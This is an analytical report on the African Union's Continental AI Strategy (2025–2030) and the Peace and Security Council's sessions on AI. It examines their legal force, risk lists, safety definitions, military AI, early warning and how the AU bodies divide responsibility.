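# The African Union Peace and Security Council's AI sessions and the Continental AI Strategy

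## The African Union bodies involved and how the two AI processes began

The African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 African states based in Addis Ababa, has two separate processes on artificial intelligence (AI). One produced the Continental AI Strategy, a plan for developing and governing AI in Africa from 2025 to 2030, which the AU's council of ministers endorsed in July 2024. The other is a series of meetings on AI and security held by the Peace and Security Council (PSC, "the Council"), the 15-member body through which the AU tries to prevent and settle conflicts. The Council held its first meeting on AI in June 2024 and three more between March 2025 and April 2026.

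The two processes overlap considerably. The strategy is mostly about farming, health, schools, start-ups and the data and electricity that AI needs, but it also has provisions on safety, security and military uses. The Council has gone well beyond armed conflict to discuss data protection, disinformation and opportunities for young people. In both processes, the AU asks governments to write their own AI policies and assigns work to the same secretariat, but different ministers and offices ran each process. A government that wants to know what the AU expects of it on AI has to read two sets of documents, which may not be consistent with each other.

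### Who decides what

The Assembly is the African Union's highest organ under the Constitutive Act, the union's founding treaty. Its members, the heads of state and government, meet at least once a year to set common policy. Under its rules of procedure, the Assembly can give directives to the other three bodies involved.

The Executive Council is the AU's council of ministers, usually foreign ministers, and meets at least twice a year. The Constitutive Act makes it responsible for many policy fields, including communications, science and technology, agriculture and health. A Specialized Technical Committee, which brings together the ministers for one sector, normally prepares an item before the Council considers it. AI reached the Council through the committee for communication and information technology (ICT).

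The Peace and Security Council has its own treaty, the *Protocol Relating to the Establishment of the Peace and Security Council*, which the African Union adopted in Durban on 9 July 2002 and which has been in force since 26 December 2003. Ten of the Council's fifteen members serve for two years and five for three. The Council can meet at the level of ambassadors (whom the AU calls permanent representatives), ministers or heads of state. The ambassadors meet at least twice a month, so they handle most of its business. According to the African Union, the Executive Council elects the Peace and Security Council's members and the Assembly endorses the choice. The two councils have little other connection, since each reports to the Assembly and neither directs the other.

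The AU Commission ("the Commission") is the AU's secretariat, which drafts policies and carries out decisions for the other AU bodies. Its Department of Political Affairs, Peace and Security (PAPS) serves the Peace and Security Council. Its Department of Infrastructure and Energy is also responsible for technology, as Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025) notes when introducing the department's commissioner, Lerato Mataboge. Her predecessor, Amani Abou-Zeid, was in charge while the department wrote the Continental AI Strategy.

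### From a working group to a strategy

The first chapter of the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) traces the drafting process to 2019, when ICT ministers in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, asked member states to set up a working group on AI. The ministers wanted the group to explore a common African position on AI, a continent-wide framework for building skills, and a think tank to recommend joint projects.

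The working group was formed (the strategy's acknowledgements name eleven of its members), but four years passed before the ministers received a text. Other AU bodies wrote about AI in the meantime. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors human rights for the AU, adopted a resolution calling on states to keep AI under human control. The same year, the AU's panel on emerging technologies and its development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, published a report on AI for economic development. Both human control and economic growth reappear as concerns in the strategy.

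In November 2023 the ICT ministers, meeting in Addis Ababa, approved a conceptual framework outlining what a continental strategy should contain. The Executive Council took it up on 14 and 15 February 2024 in decision EX.CL/Dec.1234(XLIV), the African Union's *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees* (2024), which lists the framework among the documents for endorsement, alongside a policy on child safety online and a study of digital postal services. The ministers also asked the Commission to "expedite" the strategy, together with a cybersecurity strategy and implementation roadmaps for both.

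Later texts make this mandate sound grander. Both the finished strategy and the Peace and Security Council's first communiqué on AI (the formal record of its decisions) say that the Executive Council had called for a "comprehensive, forward-looking, and action-oriented" strategy. The February decision uses none of those words about the AI strategy, and in it the ministers mainly asked for speed. Probably someone in the Commission wrote the phrase and it passed from one document to the next.

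The United Nations was to agree a Global Digital Compact at its Summit of the Future in September 2024, and the AU wanted an African text ready beforehand. So in the same February decision, the Executive Council told the Commission to write an African Digital Compact and to call an extra meeting of the ICT ministers in the first half of the year to approve it. The AI strategy followed the same timetable.

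The Commission had about four months to draft the strategy. In April 2024 it held online consultations on the benefits of AI, its risks and ethical governance, African capabilities, and regional and international cooperation. A task force guided the drafting. Its members came from the Commission's departments, AUDA-NEPAD, the working group, UN agencies and the regional economic communities (RECs), blocs such as ECOWAS in West Africa and SADC in southern Africa. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, gave technical support.

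The Infrastructure and Energy department led the work throughout. The strategy's acknowledgements also name one contributor each from PAPS, AFRIPOL (the AU's police cooperation body) and the AU's centre for research on terrorism. The security side of the AU therefore had some part in the strategy, probably a small one, though the number of names is a crude measure.

The ICT ministers held their extra meeting online from 11 to 13 June 2024. More than 130 ministers and experts attended, and the ministers endorsed both texts unanimously, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024), a press release from the last day. The Executive Council followed with decision EX.CL/Dec.1268(XLV) at its session in Accra, Ghana, on 18 and 19 July, recorded in the African Union's *Decisions* (2024) from that session.

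The AU Executive Council probably approved the strategy on 18 July 2024. *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost continent's advancement* (CGTN, 2024) quotes Abou-Zeid as saying on Friday 19 July that the approval came "yesterday". *AU Executive Council approves Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Africa* (Arthur-Mensah, 2024) reports that she told journalists in Accra that Friday that the strategy had already gone to the United Nations.

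### The Council's sessions

The Council numbers its meetings consecutively and cites each communiqué by its meeting number. Two meetings on related subjects came before the four on AI, and the Council recalled both in the African Union's *Communiqué* (2024) from its first AI session. Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the Council closely, traces the later meetings in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

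- 1097th meeting, 4 August 2022, ambassadors: emerging technologies and new media, and their impact on democratic governance, peace and security.
- 1196th meeting, 29 January 2024, ambassadors: a Common African Position (an agreed AU statement for use in international negotiations) on how international law applies in cyberspace.
- 1214th meeting, 13 June 2024, ambassadors: AI and its impact on peace and security in Africa.
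- 1267th meeting, 20 March 2025, ministers: AI and its impact on peace, security and governance in Africa.
- 1334th meeting, 9 March 2026: women's leadership in addressing emerging threats, with AI and technology-facilitated violence as the threats in question.
- 1339th meeting, 16 April 2026, ministers: AI, governance, peace and security.

The Peace and Security Council held its first session on AI five weeks before the Executive Council endorsed the strategy on 18 July, and on the same day that the ICT ministers closed their online meeting. The Peace and Security Council commended the Commission for carrying out the February decision, so its members knew a strategy was on the way. They also took note of a presentation by Abou-Zeid, who had spoken at the opening of the ICT ministers' session. When the ambassadors adopted their first package of AI decisions, they had the conceptual framework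 to build on but no endorsed strategy.

The 1214th meeting was an open session and part of the celebrations for the Council's twentieth anniversary, under the heading "Looking into the Future". Outside speakers included the UN's chief technology officer and Samson Itodo of the Nigerian civic group YIAGA Africa, who later chaired the AU's advisory group on AI.

Nine months later the Council held its first ministerial meeting on AI. Morocco's foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, chaired it, and the new Chairperson of the Commission addressed the ministers (Youssouf, 2025, *Statement of H.E. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, Chairperson of the Commission*). By then the strategy had been in place for eight months. Meeting at ministerial level brought the two processes closer in one respect, because foreign ministers usually also sit on the Executive Council. The ministers met on AI again in April 2026, under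 an Ethiopian chair, and adopted the African Union's *Communiqué* (2026).

### What force the texts have

The strategy is not binding, and states do not sign or ratify it. In the Accra decision, the Executive Council only "requests" member states to support its implementation, and in a June 2024 press release the AU called the strategy "guidance". Its main recommendation to governments is to develop national AI strategies and governance mechanisms. In the foreword, Abou-Zeid urges them to speed up its "domestication", the AU's term for turning a continental text into national policy.

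In the Accra decision, the Executive Council also stressed that the decision "should not bear any financial, legal and structural implications to the Union". This clause protects the AU's own budget and structure, which is a narrower purpose than the word "legal" might suggest. It follows a reminder of a moratorium on new AU bodies and applies to the whole decision, including Egypt's bid to host the African Games. The February decision has nearly the same clause.

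In Accra the ministers also approved an AU budget of about $608 million for 2025, about 58 percent of it from international partners, but the strategy gained no new claim on those funds. The Executive Council instead turned to development partners, the private sector and lenders such as the African Development Bank and the World Bank for resources.

The Council's communiqués have a stronger legal basis on paper. Under Article 7(3) of the African Union's protocol on the Council, member states "agree to accept and implement the decisions" of the Council, in accordance with the Constitutive Act. Under Article 7(2), the Council acts on behalf of all member states, including the forty without a seat. Article 23(2) of the Constitutive Act allows the Assembly to impose political or economic sanctions on a state that fails to comply with the Union's decisions and policies.

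The Council adopted its first AI communiqué "under Article 7" without naming a paragraph, and no paragraph of that article mentions technology. The most likely basis is Article 7(1)(r), which is broad enough to cover AI because it lets the Council decide on any other issue with implications for peace, security and stability on the continent.

But Article 7(3) obliges states to carry out only what a decision requires. When the Council imposes sanctions after a coup, which it can do under the same article, states know what they have to do. The AI communiqué of June 2024 is much less definite. In it, the Council "encourages" member states to take part in developing AI strategies and to put regulation in place, "urges" them to ensure that AI is used ethically and in line with international law, and "appeals" to those that have not ratified the Malabo Convention, the AU's treaty on cyber security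 and personal data protection, to do so. A state can accept a decision of this kind in full and still do nothing, because Article 7(3) does not make the Council's encouragement mandatory.

The Council directs most of its firmer language at the AU's own bodies and officials. It uses its strongest verb, "instructs", for a special rapporteur of the AU Commission on International Law, an expert body separate from the AU Commission. It "requests" a long list of things from the AU Commission itself. Unlike a request to a government, these requests are in effect assignments, because the AU Commission exists to serve the AU's organs. The Protocol sets no penalty for late work.

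Article 7(4) obliges member states to cooperate fully with the Council and to facilitate its action on crises and conflicts, so a government that obstructed the use of AI in an AU early warning mission could be in breach. States' other binding obligations come from international humanitarian law and human rights treaties, which already bind the states that are party to them, whether or not a weapon or surveillance system contains AI. The Malabo Convention, in force since June 2023, binds only the states that ratify it.

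## What the Continental AI Strategy says about risk, safety and security

The section on AI safety and security takes up two of the strategy's 63 pages. Most of the rest is a development plan, which the African Union sums up in five focus areas: gaining the benefits of AI, reducing its risks, building capabilities such as data and skills, cooperating within Africa and beyond, and attracting investment. A later chapter lists six because it treats governance as a separate area.

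The strategy has fifteen action areas. Eight are about getting Africans to build and use AI in government, sectors such as farming and health, private firms and start-ups, and about the data, computing, skills, research and investment that support this. Three concern cooperation among African states, a role in global AI governance, and partnerships with the rest of the world. The other four deal with risk: governance and regulation, information integrity, ethical principles, and technical standards for safety and security.

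### The risk list

Section 1.4.2 of the strategy sets out what the drafters considered the main risks of AI in Africa, in four groups.

- Environmental risks: carbon emissions, electronic waste, and the fresh water that data centres need for cooling, sometimes in places that are already short of it.
- System-level risks: bias and discrimination, and breaches of privacy, especially for children, women and girls.
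- Structural risks: wider gender gaps, lost jobs, an "AI divide" between those with access to the technology and those without, and the use of other people's intellectual property by generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content).
- Risks to African values: disinformation and hate speech, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance, foreign technology that weakens national sovereignty, and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

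The risks listed in the Continental AI Strategy are largely the concerns of people affected by AI that others have built. The list omits war, including autonomous weapons, armed groups using AI and attacks on power grids. The item closest to conflict is the effect of hate speech on social cohesion.

Two other parts of the strategy mention military matters in passing. The executive summary refers to safety and security "in civil and military settings", and a table on Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term development plan, includes a line on "AI-driven Modern Warfare". The strategy discusses the subject only in section 2.4.4.2, nearly thirty pages after the risk list.

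### What counts as safe and secure

Section 2.4.4.2 opens by defining an AI system as safe and secure if unauthorised or malicious people cannot get into it, no data breaches occur, and its operators quickly find, fix and isolate any security breach.

The Continental AI Strategy's definition of safety is a definition of cyber security. AI safety usually also covers whether a system behaves as its users intend. Under the Strategy's definition, a diagnostic tool that misses malaria in patients unlike those in its training data would still count as safe, because the failure involves no intrusion or data leak. The Strategy addresses such failures under the headings of bias and ethics, but leaves them out of its definition of safety.

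For their list of threats, the drafters turned to the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which they cite in a footnote. They kept its three groups and much of its wording, with a few additions:

- Digital threats: cyber-attacks, fraud, scams, impersonation and child sexual abuse images. The AU added illegal surveillance and technology-facilitated violence against women.
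- Political threats: fake audio, images and video that erode democratic engagement and trust in government.
- Physical threats: risks that arise as generative AI becomes part of physical systems, including critical infrastructure. The AU added military systems.

The additions on surveillance and violence against women make the list fit African concerns better. The military addition is less well supported, because the source, a UK government assessment, expressly excluded military risks. The Strategy also drops the use of generative AI to gather instructions for chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a threat that matters for a continent with many armed groups.

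The borrowed list doesn't fit the definition very well either. In the UK paper, safety and security mean the "protection, wellbeing and autonomy of civil society and the population", so the threats it lists are harms to people, many of which don't involve breaking into an AI system. For example, a criminal who clones a voice to defraud someone's family may be using a system that meets every condition in the AU's definition.

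The UK assessment looked no further than 2025, the year the AU was to start implementing its strategy. It rated full automation of computer hacking by generative AI by then as "unlikely", which on its scale means a 25 to 35 percent chance. The AU took over the threats but left out the probabilities and the end date. The cyber part of the list now looks dated. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in all 12 runs with its safeguards off. The model is one of those covered in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a December report from the UK's AI Security Institute.

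### Weapons and false alarms

The strategy contains little on autonomous weapons beyond a statement that they, along with the wider weaponisation of AI, "require attention". Elsewhere it mentions the 2021 human rights resolution on human control over AI, but it does not recommend that states keep human control over weapons.

The Continental AI Strategy gives one sentence to its most specific idea about war, which is that an AI system could wrongly predict a conflict and set off a feedback loop in which each side raises its threat posture (roughly, its readiness to fight) because the other has done so. The strategy gives no example of this.

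Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, both use AI to forecast attacks, and neither intends to attack. A's system wrongly forecasts an attack by B, and A sends 1,000 soldiers to the border as a precaution. B's system correctly detects the soldiers, and from them it forecasts an attack by A. B then sends soldiers of its own, A's system treats them as confirmation of its forecast, and A sends more.

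How far this goes depends on how strongly each state responds. Let *r* be the number of soldiers a state sends for each new soldier on the other side.

| Move | Soldiers sent if *r* = 0.5 | Soldiers sent if *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State A | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2. State B | 500 | 1,200 |
| 3. State A | 250 | 1,440 |
| 4. State B | 125 | 1,728 |
| 5. State A | 63 | 2,074 |
| 6. State B | 31 | 2,488 |
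| Total | about 1,970 | about 9,930 |

If *r* is below 1, the build-up dies away, and the total approaches 1,000 / (1 − *r*), or 2,000 soldiers when *r* is 0.5. If *r* is 1 or more, nothing in the loop itself stops the build-up.

Only the first move depends on the false forecast. If A's engineers find the mistake after the second move, soldiers will still be on both sides of the border, and both governments will have a real reason to worry. A's records will also show that B's build-up followed the forecast, so the system may seem to have been right.

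Human analysts can start the same loop, and they would often be the ones acting on the forecast. AI could make the loop worse if it shortens the time between moves or if commanders trust its forecasts too readily. The obvious safeguards are having an official check the forecast against other evidence before any troops move, and a line of communication between the two governments. The strategy proposes neither for this purpose. Both systems would still count as safe under the AU's definition, because nobody has broken into them.

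### The remedies

The African Union proposes four main safety measures in section 2.4.4.2 and another in its chapter on governance, section 2.4.1:

- an expert group to assess how AI affects peace and security in Africa, and to strengthen the continent's part in global governance of the subject;
- a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, to analyse risks to the digital space, political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure;
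- an annual conference on AI safety and security for governments, international organisations and companies;
- stronger national cyber security, with states reviewing and upgrading their capabilities and strategies in light of the risks from AI;
- a regional, independent AI Ethics Board, to review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with potentially significant effects on African societies.

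The Continental AI Strategy also calls on states to update their laws on child safety online and to train the police who enforce them. Military questions would presumably fall to the expert group, since the centre's remit does not mention them.

Most of these measures would produce research, advice or discussion, but the Ethics Board would review AI systems before they were built. The strategy does not define "large-scale" or specify whether research groups would have to apply to the board and whether it could reject them. To enforce its decisions, the board would need a legal basis, which a non-binding strategy cannot provide.

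An African board that had to approve AI models before training might also have very little to review. The Continental AI Strategy notes that the United States, China, the EU, the UK and India dominate AI development, and that Africa lacks the powerful computers needed to train large models. A laboratory in California would not have to apply to the board before training a model that millions of Africans then use.

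Some of the less prominent measures in the governance chapter would apply to imported AI systems. The Continental AI Strategy recommends public registers that list the AI systems in use in each country, the people they may affect and any incidents, and that give people a way to complain. It also recommends standards for government purchases of AI, independent bodies that can enforce rules and offer redress, and rewards for people who find flaws in AI systems. A government could do most of this without influence over the companies that train the models, so these measures may be more useful for safety than the board.

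The Strategy's eleventh action area is entirely about technical standards, but the safety section includes no action to write or adopt any. The governance chapter has only a general call for "practical tools and standards".

### Existential risk and loss of control

The Continental AI Strategy uses the word "existential" once, in section 2.4.6.3 on global AI governance. There it recommends that the AU Commission lead Africa's participation in debates on AI governance and on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It does not explain what these risks are, and none of the actions that follow deals with them specifically.

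The Continental AI Strategy also does not discuss loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The Strategy takes its threat groups from a UK paper. That paper was one part of a three-part report, and the report's main discussion paper covered loss of control, according to the UK government's press release for it, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

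The omission is understandable in a plan for countries where, as the strategy notes, power cuts are common and few institutions can train a large model. But loss of control also concerns Africa, because African governments and firms will use frontier companies' models, in some cases in the critical infrastructure and military systems on the AU's own threat list. If the Commission is to lead Africa in debates on existential risk, it will also need a position on it. The strategy leaves room to develop one by calling for African-led research on the long-term risks of AI.

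### How much weight security gets

On paper, peace and security is a priority sector. It appears among the uses of AI in the summary's first focus area, and again in the third of the strategy's objectives for 2030. The chapter on priority sectors, however, has parts only for agriculture, health, education and climate change. For each of these, the drafters describe possible uses, make recommendations and ask for a centre of excellence to collect examples. They wrote nothing similar for peace and security. (Culture, another sector in the summary, has no part of its own either.)

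The strategy's climate section calls for AI-powered early warning of floods, droughts and storms. The strategy proposes nothing similar for conflict, although the AU already has a Continental Early Warning System that collects and analyses data to anticipate it. So the strategy treats AI in security almost entirely as a source of risk, and it gives defence ministries and peacekeeping missions no guidance on using AI well.

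The AU's division of labour explains some of this, since the Infrastructure and Energy department led the drafting and communications ministers approved the text. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, also argues that the strategy belongs to a broader framework that includes the Malabo Convention, the AU Data Policy Framework and a declaration on freedom of expression. That is a fair defence of the strategy's thin treatment of cyber security and privacy, but it is less convincing on autonomous weapons and mistaken conflict forecasts, because those texts are mainly about other subjects.

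### The timetable and progress by late 2026

The strategy has two phases, following preparations in 2024. Phase one, in 2025 and 2026, is for governance frameworks, national AI strategies, fundraising and training. During this phase, the AU should also create a general advisory board on AI and designate its centres of excellence, including those that work on safety and security. A review follows in 2027, and phase two, from 2028, is for the core projects. The strategy gives no specific dates for the Ethics Board, the expert group or the annual conference, though work on all activities was meant to begin in phase one.

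Phase one is almost over, but the five-year implementation plan is hard to find. The contents list of the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), from May of that year, includes the heading "Implementation Plan" and a summary of actions and outcomes. The final version has neither and instead includes a request for the Commission to develop a plan. In April 2025, Future Media News (2025) published an AU statement, which also appears in ENA's *African Union Champions AI for Africa’s Socioeconomic Transformation*, describing the AU as already supporting member states through its five-year implementation plan. The African Union's web page for the strategy lists four related documents, but not the plan. The statement may refer to an internal document or just to the timetable in the strategy.

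The expert group is the safety measure with the clearest counterpart, the AI Advisory Group, which the Commission set up in March 2025 at the Peace and Security Council's request. The status of the Ethics Board and the safety centre is less clear. The African Union's entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, updated in May 2026, mentions neither, but it is only a short overview.

The closest match to the annual conference is an event that opened in Addis Ababa on 24 June 2026. *Cybersecurity in the age of AI* (2026), from the UN's economic commission for Africa (UNECA), describes it as the first edition of an international conference on cyber security and AI. Its subject is close to the AI safety theme that the AU had in mind, but narrower, and the two conferences may be unrelated.

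The Commission has made more visible progress on data. In December 2025 it held a four-day workshop in Addis Ababa to finalise frameworks on data sharing, cross-border data flows and open data, as reported in MEA Tech Watch's *AU Advances Continental Data Governance Frameworks to Accelerate Digital Single Market*. Souhila Amazouz, who had coordinated the AU's technical team for the AI strategy, opened the workshop. The AU has also returned to one of the threats it added to the UK list. According to Whitehead, the AU wants countries to cover AI-driven threats and technology-facilitated gender-based violence in their national plans on women, peace and security (*African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women to…*, 2026).

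National AI strategies are the main task for governments in phase one. An annex to the AU's strategy names six countries that already had one in 2024: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Williams (2026) reports in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* that those three countries had published plans by December 2026, while South Africa was still at the framework stage. Rwanda's policy dates from 2023, so it cannot be a result of the AU's strategy. Whitehead (2026) reports in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* that the bloc's ministers had a draft AI strategy before them in November 2026.

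The AU intends to create an African AI readiness index to compare countries' progress. The index was still at the planning stage in the May 2026 database entry, so there is little time to build it before the 2027 review.

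## How the Council's AI decisions relate to the strategy and who is responsible for what

### How the texts refer to each other

The Continental AI Strategy was still unfinished in June 2024, when the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214* (2024) commended the work on it. The communiqué also encouraged governments to align their AI strategies with "AU guidelines and principles", without naming any. The Peace and Security Council first welcomed the finished strategy in April 2026, 21 months after the Executive Council had endorsed it.

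Amani Africa, whose digest for March 2025 describes communiqué 1267 in detail, criticised the Council for not acknowledging the strategy at that month's ministerial meeting. It says the ministers also did not acknowledge the African Digital Compact, AUDA-NEPAD's white paper on AI or a study of AI and human rights by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The ministers did encourage states to align their national strategies with the continental framework for AI regulation. This could refer indirectly to the strategy, but they probably meant the new African regulatory framework they called for at the same meeting.

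In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on Peace, Security and Governance in Africa*, Commission Chairperson Youssouf (2025) urged states to develop strong AI regulations and suggested that the new AI Advisory Group help them. He too left out the strategy, although the Commission had already written it and it has a chapter on regulation.

The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1334* (2026), from a March meeting on AI and technology-facilitated violence against women, names three AU texts as guides to digital governance: the Digital Transformation Strategy, the Data Policy Framework and the Malabo Convention. It leaves out the Continental AI Strategy. This omission is even odder than the earlier one, because the strategy lists such violence among the threats it identifies.

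Five weeks later, in the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339* (2026), the ministers welcomed the strategy and asked member states to implement it faster, including by writing national AI strategies. The request brings the strategy to the attention of the foreign ministries and security officials who follow the Council but had little to do with drafting it. The ministers did not take up any of the strategy's safety measures by name.

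### Military uses and human control

On military AI the Council has gone well beyond the strategy's brief mention of autonomous weapons. In June 2024 the Peace and Security Council asked for three separate things:

- a Common African Position on the rules of international humanitarian law that govern AI in armed conflict;
- frameworks to oversee the responsible integration of AI in military operations;
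- options for governing AI across the continent, including its military application.

International humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians and to call off attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A common position would set out how African states think these rules apply when software helps choose the target. The frameworks would be closer to practice and could specify, for instance, what tests a system must pass before an army uses it and who is responsible for its mistakes.

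According to Amani Africa, the ministers added a request in March 2025 for an African Charter on AI with a section on its peaceful use, and they also wanted to raise awareness of the misuse of military AI by non-state actors. This is a practical concern in Africa. In its preview of the session, Amani Africa cited armed drones deployed by an Islamic State group in West Africa. A charter would bind governments at most, so it would do little to stop such a group.

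In April 2026, the Peace and Security Council advocated the "progressive development" of frameworks or a charter in line with humanitarian law and the principle of "meaningful human control". Under this principle, people must keep real control over the use of force by AI-enabled weapons. The ministers did not define such control, and how much the principle achieves depends on the definition. If an AI system proposes 100 targets an hour and an officer must approve each one, the officer has 36 seconds per target. A lenient definition would count this as human control, while a strict one would require enough time and information to reject a bad target.

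Unlike the strategy, the Council's communiqués 1214, 1334 and 1339 do not mention autonomous weapons or drones by name, even though Youssouf had warned the ministers about autonomous weapons in 2025.

### Early warning

The Council also treats AI as a tool for keeping the peace, a use that the strategy barely develops. In its 2024 communiqué, the Council asked for AI to be used in mediation, reconciliation and reconstruction after conflicts. Amani Africa reports that in 2025 the ministers proposed using AI to decide where peacekeeping missions should send troops and resources.

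The most persistent request is for early warning. In April 2026 the Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to gradually bring AI into the Continental Early Warning System (CEWS) to collect and analyse data, map risks, build scenarios and make predictions. At their February session, the heads of state in the Assembly had made a similar request for early warning systems based on AI and outer space technologies, recorded in the African Union's *Decisions, Declarations and Resolutions* (2026). These requests fill the gap that the strategy left on conflict.

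The ministers told the Commission to consider "ethical governance and capacity constraints" when adding AI to the system, but did not address the strategy's warning about false forecasts of conflict.

False alarms will matter more if the AU ties its responses to its forecasts. At the same February session, the Assembly asked PAPS to draft a guideline on early action, with triggers, thresholds and timelines, and to submit it to the Council by June 2026. The guideline might, for example, have the AU respond whenever a region's risk score passes 70 out of 100. A false alarm that sent an envoy would waste a trip and cause some embarrassment, but one that sent troops could start a build-up like the one between states A and B. PAPS would therefore do well to include a human check in the guideline.

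### Women and technology-facilitated violence

In March 2026, the Peace and Security Council urged the Commission to build a system within CEWS that tracks threats to women from the use of AI, by governments as well as armed groups. The Council's other early warning requests are for AI to be used as a monitoring tool.

The ambassadors were concerned with online harassment, disinformation and deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) that damage women's reputations and drive them out of public life. They linked this to peace and security because women work as mediators, peacekeepers and political leaders. A faked video of a mediator can make one side distrust her, and she can lose her role in the talks as a result.

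The strategy's part on gender equality covers some of this. The Council mostly added places to address the problem: the early warning system, the Common African Position (in which the AI Advisory Group is to include issues relating to women), and national action plans on women, peace and security. Governments already have the action plans, or at least a format for them, so this may be easier to carry out than most of the Council's AI requests.

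### Money, data and source code

In April 2026 the ministers turned to economic matters covered by the strategy. They asked the Commission to speed up work on an African Fund for AI, which would finance infrastructure and start-ups, including firms led by young people. The Peace and Security Council linked this to the AU's agenda on youth, peace and security, presumably because it believes armed groups find it harder to recruit young people who have work.

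The fund fits the strategy well enough, since the African Union asks the Commission for "innovative financing mechanisms" in the strategy's call for action. But when the ministers proposed the fund in March 2025, Amani Africa objected that they had not explained how it would fit with the AU's existing economic and digital strategies. The 2026 communiqué does not explain this either.

The Council's support for data localisation is harder to reconcile with the rest of the AU's work. Data localisation rules require organisations to keep data in the country or region where they collect it. The ministers see them as a way to protect Africa's "digital and data sovereignty". But the Commission has been finalising frameworks for cross-border data flows and open data, and the strategy relies on large, shared datasets.

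In the same communiqué, the ministers ask for AI systems in African languages, which data localisation could make harder to build. A good Swahili speech system would need recordings from Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda and eastern Congo. A developer would have trouble combining them if each country had to keep its recordings at home, but the problem would mostly disappear if the data only had to stay within Africa. The Council did not specify which kind of localisation it meant.

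The ministers also backed industrial policies that support technology transfer and the disclosure of source code, to help Africa catch up. Source code may be less useful than they hope, because the behaviour of a modern AI model depends mainly on its weights, the numbers set during training. A company could publish all its code while keeping the weights and training data secret. A government that wanted to inspect or adapt a foreign model would usually need access to the weights.

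The heads of state have been more relaxed about foreign technology than the Council. In February 2026 their Assembly welcomed a $1 billion initiative by the United Arab Emirates to expand AI infrastructure and services in Africa. Two months later the Council stressed the need for African sovereignty "in the entire AI ecosystem". The right contracts could allow both, for example by giving African institutions ownership of the data centres built with the money, but neither body set such a condition.

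### Did the Council move from optimism to realism?

Solomon Dersso, the founding director of Amani Africa, and Previne Habu, a researcher there, argue in *From Optimism to AI Realism* (2026) that the Council took a techno-optimist view of AI in 2024 and began to move towards a realist one in April 2026. As evidence of the early optimism, they cite a passage in communiqué 1214 about what AI could contribute to peace, democracy and development.

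That passage is hopeful, but it comes from the preamble. In the decisions that follow, the ambassadors asked for oversight of military AI, a legal position on its use in war, action against AI-generated falsehoods and guidance on data protection. Amani Africa itself had earlier read the session differently, writing in its preview of the March 2025 meeting that the Council had "most notably" recognised the risks of AI's rapid development in a regulatory vacuum.

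But the Council's position did change between 2024, when it wanted AI in "all peace processes", and 2026, when it wanted AI added "progressively". In 2026 it also listed electricity, computing power, good datasets and technical expertise as things Africa lacks. The ministers had also become much more worried about depending on technology that others control. So Dersso and Habu are right about capacity and dependence. On weapons the evidence points the other way, because in 2024 the Council gave the Commission the specific job of developing military frameworks, whereas in 2026 it only advocated frameworks in general.

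Dersso and Habu also want the Council to pay more attention to autonomous weapons, drone warfare and targeting by algorithm. This is their strongest criticism, because the communiqués contain nothing on the first two. Their other subjects are the energy and water that data centres use, jobs lost to automation, biometric surveillance and data privacy. The strategy's risk list already covers most of these, so the Council could draw on it for them and concentrate on weapons.

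### Who is responsible for what

The AU has no single document that divides up its work on AI. The division has to be pieced together from the strategy and the decisions of several bodies:

- The Department of Infrastructure and Energy leads the strategy.
- PAPS leads the security work. The Peace and Security Council told it to coordinate with Infrastructure and Energy in setting up the AI Advisory Group. The Council's own secretariat serves the group, according to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*.
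- The Special Rapporteur on International Law and Cyber Space, from the AU Commission on International Law, drafts the position on humanitarian law.
- AUDA-NEPAD is drafting continental guidelines for responsible AI and trains people in AI policy and regulation. In February 2026 the Assembly asked it to finish the guidelines.
- Member states write national strategies and laws. The RECs do the same at regional level and share the early warning work, for which they and the AU adopted a joint roadmap on AI after a workshop in Kigali in November 2025, as Amani Africa reports.

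Many tasks still have no clearly responsible department. Communiqué 1214 contains nine requests to "the AU Commission" without naming a department. Frameworks for military operations plainly belong with PAPS, but data protection guidance and harmonised AI regulation are closer to the work of Infrastructure and Energy. The Council required coordination between the two departments only on the Advisory Group and its options for governance.

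The Council also asked for two common positions in the same communiqué. The special rapporteur is to write one on humanitarian law, and the Commission one on AI's impact on peace, security, democracy and development. Both would naturally cover weapons. If the rapporteur concluded that the law already requires a human decision before each strike, and the Commission only recommended one, African diplomats would enter negotiations with two different AU positions. The rapporteur has to consult the relevant departments, which should make that less likely.

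The AU and the RECs have not settled who is responsible for what, either on AI or more generally. In February 2026, the African Union Assembly urged the Commission to finish a general framework on the division of labour, for adoption in January 2027.

### The AI champion

At the same session the Assembly endorsed Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the AU's Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health. Champions are national leaders who promote a subject politically. The endorsement is one line in a decision on the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the AU's public health agency, which suggests the role started with health.

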